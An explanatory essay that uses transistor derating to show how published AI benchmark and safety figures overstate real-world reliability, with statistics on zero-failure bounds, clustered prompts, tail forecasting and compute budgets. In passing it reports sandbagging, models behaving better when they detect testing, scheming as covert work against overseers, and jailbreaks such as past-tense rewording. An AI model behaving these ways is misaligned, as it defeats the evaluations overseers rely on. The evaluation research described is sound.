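# Derating AI capability and safety claims to realistic conditions

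## What derating means for an AI claim

In engineering, derating a component means working out how much load it can carry in the conditions where it will be used, and staying within that limit even when the manufacturer's headline figure is higher. AI developers publish figures for their systems, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses, and other people rely on those figures under conditions the developer never tested. Derating an AI claim means correcting the published figure for that difference in conditions.

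### The transistor

A power transistor controls large currents and gets hot doing so. Suppose a manufacturer rates one at 100 W, meaning that it can shed 100 watts of heat without damage while its case stays at 25°C. With the case at 65°C, the same transistor can shed only about 40 W. The 100 W figure is true, but it is at best useless to someone who is building equipment that runs hot and doesn't know that the rating assumes 25°C.

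Real data sheets print the correction next to the rating. For the 2N3055, a common power transistor, element14's *DataSheet 2N3055* (2012) lists 115 W at a case temperature of 25°C and a derating factor of 0.657 W per degree above that. NSCC's *7.5 Power Transistor Data Sheet Interpretation*, a college textbook chapter, explains how to combine the two:

P = P₂₅ − D × (T − 25)

Here P₂₅ is the rating at 25°C, D the derating factor and T the actual case temperature. At 100°C the formula gives 115 − 0.657 × 75, or about 66 W.

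The whole derating curve, including the 0.657, follows from one constant and one temperature limit. Heat has to travel from the chip to the case, so each watt makes the chip 1.52°C hotter than the case. The US military specification for the part, *MIL-PRF-19500/407E*, caps the chip at 200°C. A case at 25°C therefore leaves 175 degrees of headroom, which allows 175 divided by 1.52, or 115 W. A case at 100°C leaves 100 degrees, which allows 66 W.

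Engineers also use "derating" for a deliberate precaution. *Derating* (2021), a standard from ECSS, which the European Space Agency, national space agencies and European industry run together, defines it as an intentional reduction of stress below the rating. Under the standard, for instance, designers run a connector at half its rated current. One reason it gives for derating is protection from unexpected anomalies. The US Navy's definitions, in NAVSEA's *Derating*, cover both derating for hot surroundings and derating for extra margin in critical applications. ECSS says there are "many misunderstandings about ratings vs derating".

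The military chart for the 2N3055 shows the two senses of "derating" separately. Its top line follows the 200°C limit, and the parallel lines below it are for designers who prefer to keep the chip at 150, 125 or 110°C. With the case at 100°C, the top line allows about 66 W and the 125°C line about 16 W. Heat forces the reduction from 115 W to 66 W, but a designer chooses the further reduction to 16 W to keep the chip cooler. For AI claims, it helps to reserve "derating" for the forced reduction and call the chosen one a safety margin.

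### The same correction for an AI system

Most published AI figures come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. For many benchmarks, testers run the model inside a harness, software that gives it tools and memory and lets it take repeated steps. The same model can score differently in a different harness.

The nominal figure is the published number, measured under conditions the publisher chose, and corresponds to the 115 W. The test conditions are everything the testers fixed for the measurement, such as the tasks, prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. The operating conditions are those the system will meet in use, including foreseeable adverse ones. Derating means estimating from the nominal figure what a user can rely on under the operating conditions.

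The scoring rule alone can create a large gap between an AI system's test results and its performance in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. An automatic test that checks only whether code runs would count that as a success. The required success rate matters as well. The same report cites 2025 measurements in which the best systems completed half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer models manage much longer tasks, but a task length still means little without the success rate it assumes.

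That report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and give several causes. Models may have trained on the benchmark's own questions, a problem called data contamination that most developers neither track nor disclose. Multiple-choice formats let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Automated tests in a controlled setting leave out much of what makes real work hard. In one medical study they cite, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The report synthesizes many separate studies, and it supports the claim that tests tend to overstate usefulness much better than it supports any estimate of how much, so it can't be used to convert a score of 80% into a real-world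 figure such as 60%.

Hardly any AI researcher would call this work derating, a term from outside the field. Most of it goes by other names. Social scientists use the term external validity for whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. People who test for dangerous abilities use elicitation to mean drawing out a model's full capability with better prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. In safety frameworks, the usual terms are margins and buffers. A single word for all of this is convenient because several of these groups often work with the same published number.

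The numbers also appear in three kinds of document. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its testing and known risks. A capability report, often part of the system card, covers what the model can do and whether it is near a danger threshold. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024), which adapts the method to advanced AI, notes that six industries in the UK already use it.

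### Corrections that are not derating

Developers apply a safety margin after they make the estimate. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises testers to set the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, then test at that level and within some margin of it. A developer that acts on a result inside the margin is taking a precaution, not claiming that the model has reached the dangerous level.

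In practice, a safety margin can be hard to distinguish from a correction for a known underestimate. One developer writes in its safety framework that it may test more often, or adjust the alert threshold of its tests, if the rate of progress suggests that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this buffer probably reflects an assumption that today's tests underestimate what the model will do after later improvements, and asks the developer to make that explicit. The request matters because a buffer that only makes up for a known underestimate leaves no margin.

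A confidence interval accounts for luck in which tasks were drawn. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks that the testers drew at random from a large pool. A standard 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, because another hundred tasks from the same pool would have given a somewhat different score. With 10,000 tasks, the interval shrinks to about one percentage point either side. The testers would then know the model's score on that pool very precisely, but they would have learned nothing more about how it does on other kinds of tasks.

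A false claim needs to be retracted, not derated. If the transistor burns out at 80 W with its case at 25°C, the 100 W label was wrong, and a temperature curve can't correct it. A vendor's claim of 90% is also false if its own test logs show 70%. ECSS similarly bars hardware designers from using derating to justify upgrading a component's quality level. Contamination is a borderline case. The model did get the score, but the score partly measures memory, so the remedy is a new test with fresh questions.

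People also read accurate scores as evidence of something broader. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what exactly a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of hard science questions that companies often cite to support broad claims about reasoning. The brief distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly (accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which they cannot (intelligence). Derating applies to criteria, so it can use accuracy on one set of science questions to estimate accuracy on a harder or messier set, but it can't show that a model has "graduate-level reasoning".

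### Which way to correct

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of breaking into practice computers, and a company is considering buying a defensive tool that uses this model to search the company's own network for weak points. The company should plan on a success rate below 60%, because its network is larger and messier than the test exercises, and any weak point the tool misses stays open.

An assessor at a safety institute uses the same 60% to judge whether the model would be dangerous if criminals used it. Criminals may write better prompts than the testers did, build a better harness, train the model further or let it try more often, so the assessor should assume more than 60%.

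The cautious way to correct a figure depends on how it will be used. Caution usually means lowering claims of usefulness or protection and raising estimates of dangerous capability. These two corrections are compatible because they concern different users under different conditions, and each guards against the mistake that would do the most damage.

Whether derating lowers or raises a score depends on how the score is used, not on whether it measures capability or safety. Some developers use one model to screen another model's output for signs of an attack. The screening model's detection rate is a capability score, but people's protection depends on it, so derating lowers it. When a developer argues that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm (an inability argument), derating raises the capability score.

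Capability estimates may sometimes need adjusting upward. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts critics' point that current tests may significantly underestimate what a model can do, since an unknown prompting technique could bring out more dangerous behaviour, and proposes treating the results as lower bounds. Bengio and colleagues document how benchmarks overstate usefulness, but they also observe that scores depend heavily on the particular prompts and examples. This makes it hard to show with confidence that a system *cannot* do some dangerous task, because a failed attempt may reflect a bad prompt.

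How far to adjust a capability score upward is much less clear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a sensible target: the capability that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of extra prompting, training or computing. But the paper acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve the score, so testers have no natural stopping point. They could put in more effort than any likely attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves the right amount open.

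ECSS warns that too much derating leads to oversized, heavy and expensive equipment. Similarly, derating AI claims too much could lead buyers to reject a useful tool or a developer to withhold a harmless model. The rule of direction determines whether to adjust a claim up or down, but not by how much.

### Where the analogy breaks

For the 2N3055, somebody measured the curve, and physics explains its shape. An AI system seldom has either.

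The horizontal axis of a derating curve can be case temperature, a single quantity that anyone can measure with a cheap probe, but the conditions that affect an AI system are many and have no common scale. In studies that Bengio and colleagues collect, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Irrelevant sentences in a maths problem lowered accuracy. A website pop-up could derail an agent's whole task. Each of these results is a point on some curve, but nobody knows how to connect the points or how many other conditions would need their own axes.

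Two systems can also share a nominal figure but behave very differently in use. In another of these studies, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. This is probably the most awkward result for anyone hoping for a standard correction factor, because a factor taken from the original model would be wrong for the warm one, and the benchmark score would not reveal the error.

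A designer can trust the transistor's formula at 83°C even if no one tested it at that temperature, because the thermal resistance stays the same between the tested points. Researchers often cannot trace why an AI model produced a given output, so they have no comparable basis for predicting its behaviour between tested conditions. Bengio and colleagues note that mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet quantified reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

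Attackers also complicate derating for AI claims. ECSS models failure as an overlap between two statistical distributions, the stress on a component and its strength, and derating moves the stress away from the overlap. That works when nobody is choosing the stress to cause a failure, but someone trying to get past a model's safeguards searches for the overlap. Researchers got around safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In experiments, models have also performed worse under test than in use, which transistors don't do. This pattern is known as sandbagging.

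Finally, AI models keep changing, whereas a 2N3055 transistor made in 2012 still has its 2012 derating curve, give or take some ageing. Developers keep improving their models, and some of the abilities they want to add would undo an earlier assurance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this point about Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, that is, covertly work against the people in charge of them. Some of the abilities that scheming relies on, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make for a better product, so the developer is working to add them. The reviewers want developers to justify how long such an argument stays valid and to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

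Some parts have no usable derating curve. For component families that lack experimental data and a failure history, ECSS gives no load ratio and refers the designer to a reliability specialist. Most AI systems are closer to these parts than to the 2N3055.

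## Statistical theory: how much a test result can support

Some corrections to a published figure need no new experiment. A reader can work out how high the true failure rate might be from the number of prompts in a safety test and the number of failures. With data on what people ask the system, they can also estimate how often the failure would occur in use. Both calculations are short, but each depends on assumptions that real tests often violate.

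### No failures in 520 prompts

AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a developer gives all of them to a model and finds no harmful answers, the observed failure rate is 0%. The usual formula for a margin of error uses the observed rate, so it gives a margin of zero too. That margin can't be right, because a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would very probably get the same result. *Position* (2025) argues against relying on such formulas for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions.

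Medical statisticians have the same problem with small drug trials in which no patient comes to harm. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact answer. If every prompt has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

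p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts this gives 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, 3/n is a good approximation (0.58% here). Doctors call this approximation the rule of three.

The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 0.57% would pass this test with no failures less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model's rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, which would also depend on what one believed about the model beforehand. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes the paradox that a side effect nobody observed can be listed as more frequent than it really is. Similarly, a test of 50 prompts with no failures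 gives a bound of 5.8%, which is higher than 0.57% only because the test is smaller.

The same formula also gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes the test. A model that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 0.999^520 chance, or 59.4%, of passing all 520. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this the probability of false certification. Getting it below 5% for that model takes 2,995 prompts. Carter and Woolson recommend doing this calculation before a trial starts. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose hearing. Because that rate is so high, seven patients with no hearing loss are enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%.

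All of this assumes that the scorer catches every harmful answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report of zero harms. AI developers often use another model as the scorer. If that model catches only 80% of harmful answers, the bound on the true rate rises from 0.57% to 0.72%.

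### When 520 prompts are worth fewer

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, or several paraphrases of one request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds less information than the first. Statisticians call such a group a cluster and correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. It equals the total number of prompts when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of clusters when ρ is 1.

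Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 274. Putting 274 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.1%. Kaur warns that this step is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance and the zero-failure formula isn't based on one. A beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 0.8% for the same case. The shortcut is therefore right to raise the bound, but raises it too much here.

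Real correlations may well be higher than 0.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of clustering on results from Anthropic's models. MGSM, a maths benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Its correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions were worth about 700 independent ones, which implies a ρ of 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05, so 9,622 questions were worth roughly 1,030 independent ones. These are accuracy scores, and refusals may cluster more or less tightly than correct answers do.

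Asking the same question several times also creates clusters. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The testers sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and found a problem on four prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer because the card doesn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640. According to the card, one of the four prompts went wrong in about half of its samples, as expected when ρ is high.

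The customary minimum for clustering corrections is about 50 clusters, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on cultural values. With fewer, the corrected errors still tend to be too small. The imaginary test with 52 templates only just meets this minimum. For small clustered tests, *Position* instead favours a Bayesian calculation that models the clusters explicitly.

### What a clean result can prove

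A confidence bound doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur addresses that in a July 2026 preprint about red-team evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. She compares two hypotheses: either the model fails at some worrying rate p, or it fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its chance under the safer one:

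Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio Λ of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for safety. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. For a worrying rate of 1 in 100, Λ is 0.07, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the worrying one from 50% to about 7%. For a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77, and the probability would fall only to 44%.

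How small the ratio needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds. The regulator should then insist on a ratio of 0.01, a hundredfold shift in the odds. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts, all answered safely, each claim would need:

| Claim after a clean test | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
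|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate had under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A developer can report an upper confidence bound from a test of any size. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support every claim in the table at a rate of 1 in 100, but only the weakest claim at 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models is harder still, because testers need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate.

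The table also implies a floor. If testers can afford at most N independent prompts and want the likelihood ratio to reach some threshold τ, the lowest rate about which a clean result can tell them enough is roughly

p_min = −ln τ / (N × ½)

With 100,000 prompts and a modest threshold of 0.5, p_min is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for failures rarer than that, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures.

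Recalculation confirms the sample sizes in the table. The mathematics is elementary, as she acknowledges, and the bound for zero events goes back at least to a 1983 medical paper. The preprint adds the application to AI tests. Its exact numbers, including "1 in 72,000", depend on her assumptions about the harm rates and about budgets, which she takes to limit tests to 100,000 prompts. The required numbers would also drop by half if the safer model almost never failed, instead of failing half as often as the other model. Even so, a 520-prompt test would still be too small for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

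Her most striking result is that, at a rate of 1 in 100, finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. The figure is right, but at that rate finding one is also evidence for safety, because a model that failed 1 time in 100 would be expected to give about five harmful answers. Finding none is just stronger evidence for the same conclusion. With 520 prompts, there is only a narrow range of rates, between about 1.3 and 2.7 per 1,000, where one harmful answer counts against the model and finding none is still the stronger evidence. Below that range, one harmful answer is the stronger evidence.

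A safety failure can settle whether a model has a capability, which a test without failures can't do. If testers get a model to produce working instructions for a weapon and can reproduce the result, the model is capable of it. If they can't get the instructions, the model may be incapable, or it may be capable but seldom comply, and the test results would be nearly the same in either case.

### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

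The likelihood ratio does not require fixed prompts. A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's replies has some chance q₁ of getting harmful output from an unsafe model and some chance q₀ of getting it from an acceptable one. If the attacker fails n times, the ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ. Kaur uses this to make the preprint's most useful point, that an attack's success rate is a poor guide to its value as a test.

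If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match it at a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000. If another attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt gives 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67, and even five failures don't quite match one failure of the first attack. (These two results are nearly equal, although a caption in the preprint puts the difference at two orders of magnitude. Per attempt, the gap is a factor of about five.) An attack that works equally often on both kinds of model can't help tell them apart, however high its success rate.

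The percentages here are only illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers build such models, but Kaur finds that developers almost never publish how often the attack succeeds on them. Measuring q₀ is harder still because it requires a model known to be acceptable. And if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better, the q₁ from the reference model will be too high.

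When an expert adjusts each message to the last reply, the whole series counts as one attempt, even if it runs to a hundred messages. For a second attempt, someone, ideally a different person, has to start again from scratch. Counting each of the hundred messages as an attempt would inflate the sample size, n, a hundredfold in the developer's favour.

### Why more of the wrong prompts don't help

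If a model refused every harmful request in English and complied with every one in Welsh, a test with a million English prompts would find no failures. The zero-failure bound would be 3 in a million, which would be correct for English, but the failure rate for a service in Wales might be close to 100%.

Kaur gives the general argument. A clean result limits the average failure rate over the distribution that the test prompts came from. But the failures might all lie in a region that makes up almost none of that distribution and almost all of the deployment distribution. Without a further assumption linking the two distributions, the result therefore puts no limit on failures in deployment, however large the sample.

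The statistical methods rely on a weaker form of the linking assumption. Miller treats benchmark questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool of questions. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population has to be broader, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not on that population. Both calculations generalize only to similar questions, and other evidence is needed to establish whether users will ask such questions.

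There is some evidence that safety benchmark prompts don't resemble real use. Kaur measured the textual similarity between prompts from two popular safety benchmarks and 9,089 real opening messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a benchmark of attacks is supposed to differ from ordinary chat. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

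Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without any attempt to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. For the most dangerous of the 25 rewrites, which meant the same thing, the estimate was 19%. Comparing the original with the worst of 25 rewrites exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but a chatbot's users will together try far more than 25 wordings.

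### From a failure rate to a number of incidents

Suppose the test prompts do resemble the requests that users make. A failure rate per harmful request still isn't a rate per user or per day. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose to multiply it by how common that kind of request is:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

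They take refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the sums come out like this:

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Unrefused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
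| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The figures here follow the paper's appendix, because its main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two categories. The model is about nine times as likely to comply with a sexual request as with a request about self-harm. After weighting, exposure differs about a thousandfold, mostly because of what people ask for rather than how the model responds.

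Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a risk estimate, and they note that WildChat's users may not be typical. The method also assumes that the requests in each category are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, which is doubtful if the benchmark collects extreme examples and most real messages are mild. It counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and it ignores severity. Eleven bad answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 11,500 pieces of erotica, so ranking categories by exposure alone could lead a safety team to prioritize the wrong ones.

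Multiplying the failure rate by the volume of use gives the expected number of incidents. A failure rate of one in a million, on a million requests a day, means one harmful answer a day on average, although about 37% of days would have none. The clean AdvBench run establishes little by this measure, because its bound of 0.57% is compatible with 5,700 harmful answers per million harmful requests. If one in a thousand of a service's million daily requests is harmful, the bound allows nearly six harmful answers a day.

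Yu and colleagues multiply a longer chain of factors to estimate the expected cost of copyright lawsuits. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who send ten requests each, or about 3.65 million requests a year. Roughly 1% of requests follow a known jailbreak pattern, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. In a benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced protected text in 0.6% of such attempts. About one copyright complaint in 500 leads to a lawsuit, and a typical US award of statutory damages is about $31,600. The expected cost is about $10,000 a year if every factor is rounded to a power of ten or so, and about $13,000 without the rounding.

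The agreement supports the arithmetic but not the inputs. No one knows what share of jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so the calculation in effect assumes that all of them do. It also ignores users who ask for protected text without a jailbreak. The last factor, $31,600, is the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost should use the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull upwards. If the awards follow a log-normal curve, as the paper's figures roughly suggest, the average is about 13 times higher, and so is the expected cost. Yu and colleagues say they wanted typical conditions, not the worst case, but with losses this uneven, the rare large ones make up most of the average.

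### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

Multiplying by volume requires a failure rate, and a test with no failures gives only an upper bound on it. Measuring how close each prompt came to failing can provide more information from the same prompts. A model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses nine times may succeed on the tenth. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.6% when they sampled one answer per request to 74% when they sampled 10,000. For the most robust model, Olmo 3 7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

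With 10,000 samples per request, the automated judge's mistakes start to matter. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would, on average, find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of perfectly safe requests. The Olmo result suggests that the judge in this experiment makes false alarms less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase may still come from the judge's errors.

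*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses these hidden probabilities to predict how a model will behave on far more prompts than were tested. For each prompt, the researchers measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. They then look only at the highest values. The highest probability among 1,000 prompts shows roughly what to expect from a one-in-a-thousand prompt, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts will also contain worse, one-in-100,000 prompts.

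The forecast relies on a regularity in how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. In the tail, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the negative logarithm of that probability by about the same factor. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The negative base-10 logarithm has fallen from 8 to 5, a factor of 0.625. It should then fall to about 3.1 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a probability of 1 in 1,300, and to about 2 for the worst in 100,000, or 1 in 90. Test prompts that almost never elicit the behavior can thus be evidence that some prompt in deployment will elicit it fairly often. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities and extend the line.

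The test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically generated prompts for each. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones. That improvement matters because underestimates are the dangerous mistake here. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts are better suited to deciding whether to investigate further than to deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

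Most of those tests measured the probability of one exact sentence because that takes little compute, but a model could give the same dangerous advice in many other words. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, and the forecasts were still accurate. To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it complies more readily, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original's failure rate, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. This partly solves the problem Kaur describes, because the sample no longer has to be large enough to contain natural failures. However, the method works for only one prompt at a time and requires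 access to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but those prompts were not very new. They randomly split 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Because each request had 25 rewrites, practically every request in the second group also had versions in the first. This is the clustering problem again, and holding out whole requests would have made the test harder.

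Both methods assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest meeting the assumption by sampling prompts from past use or a small beta test. Their method also assumes that the tail follows a particular mathematical shape (a Gumbel distribution) and that the sample is large enough to reach the tail. A fit to ten points depends heavily on which prompts were sampled. Unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers didn't learn from refusals.

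The forecasts are also limited by how far they extrapolate. The largest gap that Jones and colleagues checked was about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests spans six. They expect the trend to continue, and it may, but nobody has checked it over that range. If a forecast puts a risk at one in a billion, the chance that one of its assumptions is wrong is probably far larger.

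## Controlled tests: changing the budget, the harness, the scoring and the number of attempts

The calculations so far can show how uncertain a score is under given test conditions, but not how it would change if the model had more computing time or different software around it. To find that out, testers keep the model the same, change a condition and run the test again. Several groups did this in 2026, and some of the differences they found are larger than the gaps between the top models on a leaderboard.

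### Budget

AI models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are on average a little shorter than a word. An agent is a model that works through a task in repeated steps, each of which uses tokens. Testers usually cap the total to keep costs down, and an agent that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was close to a solution.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much these caps lower scores in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts it was told after each answer whether it was correct. All the models used the same simple harness, which summarised the older parts of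 a long attempt and let the model submit up to 999 answers. The researchers recorded when each correct answer arrived, so they could use one long attempt to work out what the score would have been at every smaller cap.

They then compared the score at the largest budget with the score at the budget that published tests normally use. The last column here divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets:

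| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
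| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. On Terminal-Bench, the improvement was small mainly because they barely raised the budget. Scores rose 1.3 points with a budget only 1.4 times larger, which is nearly the same pace as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The FrontierMath result is shaky because they used only 12 of its problems, so each problem is worth more than eight points.

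Increasing the token budget from a lower starting point gives a much larger gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro by about 25% (it is unclear whether this means percent or percentage points). The two results are compatible, because published tests on these benchmarks have used anything from under 1 million tokens to the upper limits in the table. Correcting a published score for a larger budget therefore requires knowing the original budget. A SWE-bench Pro score from a test at 1 million tokens probably needs a large upward correction, and one from a test at 16 million needs hardly any.

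On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. That is plausible, but McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible causes, including a grader that no longer distinguishes good answers from better ones.

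The budget has a large effect on time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. On tasks that require breaking into a practice system, AISI estimates that a 20-fold increase in budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the 80% horizon of the best current models sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. A token cap affects the longest tasks most, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

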